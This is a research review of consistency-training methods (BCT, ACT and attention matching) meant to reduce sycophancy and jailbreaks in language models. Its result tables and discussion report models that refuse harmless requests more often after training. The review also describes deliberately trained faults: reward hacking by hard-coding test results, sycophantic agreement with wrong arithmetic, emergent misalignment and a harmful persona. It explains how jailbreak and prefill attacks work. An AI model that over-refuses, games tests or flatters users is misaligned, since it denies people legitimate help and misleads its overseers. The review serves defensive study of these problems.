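Suppose each answer has a score, with 0 for a correct answer and 1 for one that gives in to the user. The score is s + a for the clean prompt and s + b for the wrapped prompt, where s is a weight shared by both. Training starts from s = 0, a = 0 and b = 1, and minimises half the squared difference between the two scores in very small gradient steps.

| Held side | Final answer to the clean prompt | Final answer to the wrapped prompt |
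|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the current clean answer, detached | −1 | −1 |
| the original clean answer | −0.5 | 0 |
| the original clean answer, with the clean prompt also trained towards it | 0 | 0 |

If neither side is held fixed, the clean and wrapped answers converge to their midpoint, so the model becomes partly sycophantic even on prompts that contain no suggestion. Detaching the current clean answer prevents that, but lowering s to correct the wrapped answer also lowers the clean answer. The two agree only at −1, which represents an overcorrection such as contradicting a user who is right.

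Using a stored copy of the original clean answer as the target brings the wrapped answer to exactly 0. The clean answer still drifts to −0.5, because no term in the loss keeps it in place. Training on clean prompts as well removes this drift. A real network has many more weights that can distinguish the two prompts, so its side effects could be much smaller.

### Matching words or matching activations

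*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced BCT, the version that works on the model's words. The model first answers the clean prompts, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give those answers to the wrapped prompts, so nobody has to label the right answers. Training against one kind of bias also reduced biased reasoning on eight others. The method needs a prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, models sometimes favour an answer because of its place in a list, and every list has an order.

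Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested BCT on larger models and added activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. The loss is the average, over layers and token positions, of

‖h(wrapped; θ) − sg(h(clean; θ₀))‖²

where h is the list of numbers that the network passes from one layer to the next, θ stands for the trained weights and θ₀ for the weights at the start of training. Because training never changes θ₀, the sg is redundant here, and the freezing does the work. BCT's targets are frozen too, since the initial model writes them all before training begins.

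A token's activations depend on everything before it, so flattery placed before a question changes the activations on the question's tokens. ACT compares activations only on the tokens that both prompts end with, which usually include the question but not the added text. Comparing all positions made training diverge.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion, and overwrote its activations on the prompt with those from the clean version. The model avoided sycophancy 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Overwriting a single layer gave 65 per cent. Training the model with ACT raised the rate to 64 per cent, about two fifths of the gain from full overwriting.

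### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model resisted the user's wrong suggestion. The last column uses answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, in place of the model's own.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
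| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

ACT and BCT performed about equally well, and accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points. Training on the older model's answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. A fixed target can therefore still make a model worse if it comes from a weaker model.

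For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the clean request but complied with the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. That left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, if a model complied with a clean harmful request, the method would train it to comply with the wrapped version too.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in per cent, include two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

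| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests that it used to answer. ACT stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer of these refusals. ACT's trade-off was much better on Gemma 2 27B, where the attack success rate on ClearHarm fell from 71.3 to 13.5 per cent and refusals of harmless requests did not rise.

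The refusals resemble the drift of the clean answer in the toy example, because the jailbreak data contained no harmless requests to keep the model's behaviour on such requests from changing. Developers normally include some, and Irpan and colleagues expect that doing so would solve much of the problem. They left harmless requests out to compare the methods in isolation. The two harmless test sets are also small (86 and 105 prompts) and far from typical, so the results on them overstate what an ordinary user would notice.

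The DPO runs treated the clean answer as preferred and the wrapped answer as rejected, which pushes the model away from its bad answer as well as towards the good one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO stopped no more attacks than BCT overall and led to more refusals on WildJailbreak. Refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash did less harm than GPT-3.5's answers did in the sycophancy test, perhaps because Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation old.

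BCT and ACT seem to change the network in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, while ACT brought them closer together but hardly lowered BCT's loss. Applying both to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked about as well as BCT alone.

### When the clean answer has the fault too

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that self-consistency should be a general training goal. They attribute sycophancy, confident errors and inconsistent logic to specifying and judging each output separately. But self-consistency only requires a model's answers to agree with each other, so a self-consistent model can still give bad answers.

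Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They first trained each model to misbehave in one of four ways. Some models cheated on tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected results of tests (reward hacking). Others showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, relied on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews (a spurious correlation), or agreed with users' wrong arithmetic. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault again.

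Only BCT and ACT use pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. The other five methods train on new answers from the faulty model, and differ in how they choose or edit those answers. For example, one takes the most probable of three samples, and another asks the model to improve its own draft. Self-training serves as a control, in which the model learns from a single answer it generates for each prompt, without selection or editing. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion weights.

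| Fault | Average rate before | Five methods without prompt pairs | Self-training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −7.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −0.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +1.2 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | −0.7 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72 per cent of runs and reward hacking in 63 per cent, but sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent. BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, which is compatible with chance, and ACT in 2 of 20, which is not.

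Africa and Mani explain the pattern by how stable each fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms, so an answer that cheats in one sample may not cheat in the next, and training for consistent answers weakens it. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, is one simple habit that survives rewording. They compared the training answers that an 8-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model gave to the same prompts, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models, not one model's answers as the prompt changes.

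For methods that pick the best of several samples, they also prove that selection amplifies a fault if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. If half the samples are sycophantic and these always score highest, taking the best of three gives a sycophantic answer 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice, the score was usually a poor predictor of whether an answer was faulty, and training on one unselected sample often reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among up to 16. They conclude that most of the effect comes simply from training on the model's own outputs. Sycophancy may be an exception, because plain self-training left it nearly unchanged while four of the five selecting and editing methods increased it. Plain self-training also sampled its answers differently from most of those methods, which could explain part of the gap.

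Two other results limit how far the pattern generalises. Across the five methods without prompt pairs, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a Llama model that had only been pretrained before it acquired the fault, but hardly changed in the chat version. In the 70-billion-weight models, the same methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models cheat more coherently, but they trained each of these models with only one random seed.

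The paper gives a simpler explanation of why sycophancy rose under BCT and ACT in its experiments but fell in Irpan and colleagues'. Irpan and colleagues started from normally aligned models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly good. The paper's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the paper's example of a clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

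### Live or initial targets

Africa and Mani's ACT also differs from the original in what it holds fixed. Their appendix describes two passes at every training step. The first records and detaches the activations for the clean prompt, and the second trains the model on the wrapped prompt. The appendix doesn't mention storing a copy of the initial weights or switching off the small set of added weights that training adjusts, so the targets, as described, come from the live model and change after every update. The appendix describes the same way of computing targets for BCT, although in the main text the model writes a complete answer first.

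If the targets come from the current weights, the loss is zero whenever the two sets of activations match, however far both have moved from their initial values. This set-up resembles SimSiam without its predictor, which collapsed to constant outputs despite the stop-gradient. Targets from the initial weights prevent this collapse, because a network with constant activations can't match them.

After training with ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28 and 26 per cent on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52 per cent. Collapse would explain the low scores, but the paper doesn't measure it. There may also be a problem in the evaluation, because the paper's breakdown of scores by base model doesn't match its breakdown by method.

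If the damage is real, it makes the results for both methods harder to interpret. A model that can barely answer questions is also bad at cheating, so the large falls in reward hacking would be less impressive. It would also struggle to correct a user's arithmetic, and the sycophancy judge could only label answers "agreed" or "corrected".

Freezing the targets at the start of consistency training would have stopped them from drifting but would not have removed the fault, because the model already had it. The fixed targets have to come from a model, or at least a set of prompts, known to produce good behaviour. One of Africa and Mani's tests partly supports this. When they replaced half the training answers with answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fault, the reduction in reward hacking doubled. But answers from a 70-billion-parameter model without the fault nearly eliminated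 the reduction, so the source apparently also has to resemble the trained model.

### Other parts of the network

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid live targets in their new methods without storing a second model. They train only a small set of added weights and switch these off when the model reads the clean prompt, so the base model always supplies the targets. Besides BCT and ACT, they try matching the network's attention (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the activations inside its MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

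One test used multiple-choice questions to measure how much more often a model chose a wrong answer after the user suggested it. On average across five models, 4 per cent of this effect remained after ACT, 2 per cent after attention matching, 19 per cent after MLP matching and 78 per cent after BCT. All four methods did poorly on a broader test of agreement with users' opinions, where 50 per cent agreement would mean no sycophancy. The base models agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and the trained models between 78 and 84 per cent.

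BCT did much worse here than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, including on jailbreaks. For Gemma 3 4B, BCT raised the success rate of attacks on ClearHarm from 51 to 61 per cent, whereas in Irpan and colleagues' experiments it cut the rate from 88.8 to 33.7 per cent. One possible reason is that Gautam and colleagues trained on only 65 to 175 filtered prompts per model. Attention matching did best, lowering the average attack success rate from 35 to 27 per cent, but it raised the rate from 6 to 27 per cent for a Qwen model that had refused nearly everything. The comparison with ACT is unreliable because the summary of results lists ACT figures identical to BCT's, while according to another table ACT wasn't tested on jailbreaks.

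The methods differ more clearly on other attacks. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial". Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and ACT and attention matching have nothing to correct. BCT compares the predictions for the reply, and it cut the extra compliance caused by the attack to zero, from 52 per cent in a Llama model and 36 per cent in a Gemma model.

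BCT was also the only method that worked when users rejected every answer for 20 turns, which makes Gemma 3 27B's replies increasingly distressed. By the last turn, 62 per cent of its replies to everyday requests showed high distress. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 85 and 90 per cent. Most of the long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so matching activations does little to specify the right behaviour, whereas BCT gives the model a calm reply to imitate.

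However, that calm reply is a good target only in some situations. After the same training, the model was more willing to adopt a harmful persona when facts about that person followed the question, and its alignment score on this test fell from 78 to 48 out of 100. The paper also reports that the training raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from 49 to 87 per cent, but an appendix labels the same two numbers as refusal rates, so the effect on jailbreaks is unclear.

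The last test shows that a model with a known fault can still supply its own fixed targets. Gautam and colleagues trained three models on narrow harmful data with inoculation prompting, which ties the bad behaviour to a system prompt that describes it. On data about extreme sports, the models almost never gave misaligned answers without that prompt, but did so 29 to 40 per cent of the time with it. They then collected 200 answers given without the prompt and trained each model to give them with the prompt in place. Misalignment fell to nearly zero, both with all 200 answers and with the about 126 left after filtering for alignment and coherence. The training also protected against most paraphrases of the prompt, but worked less well against the most extreme general instructions to be malicious.
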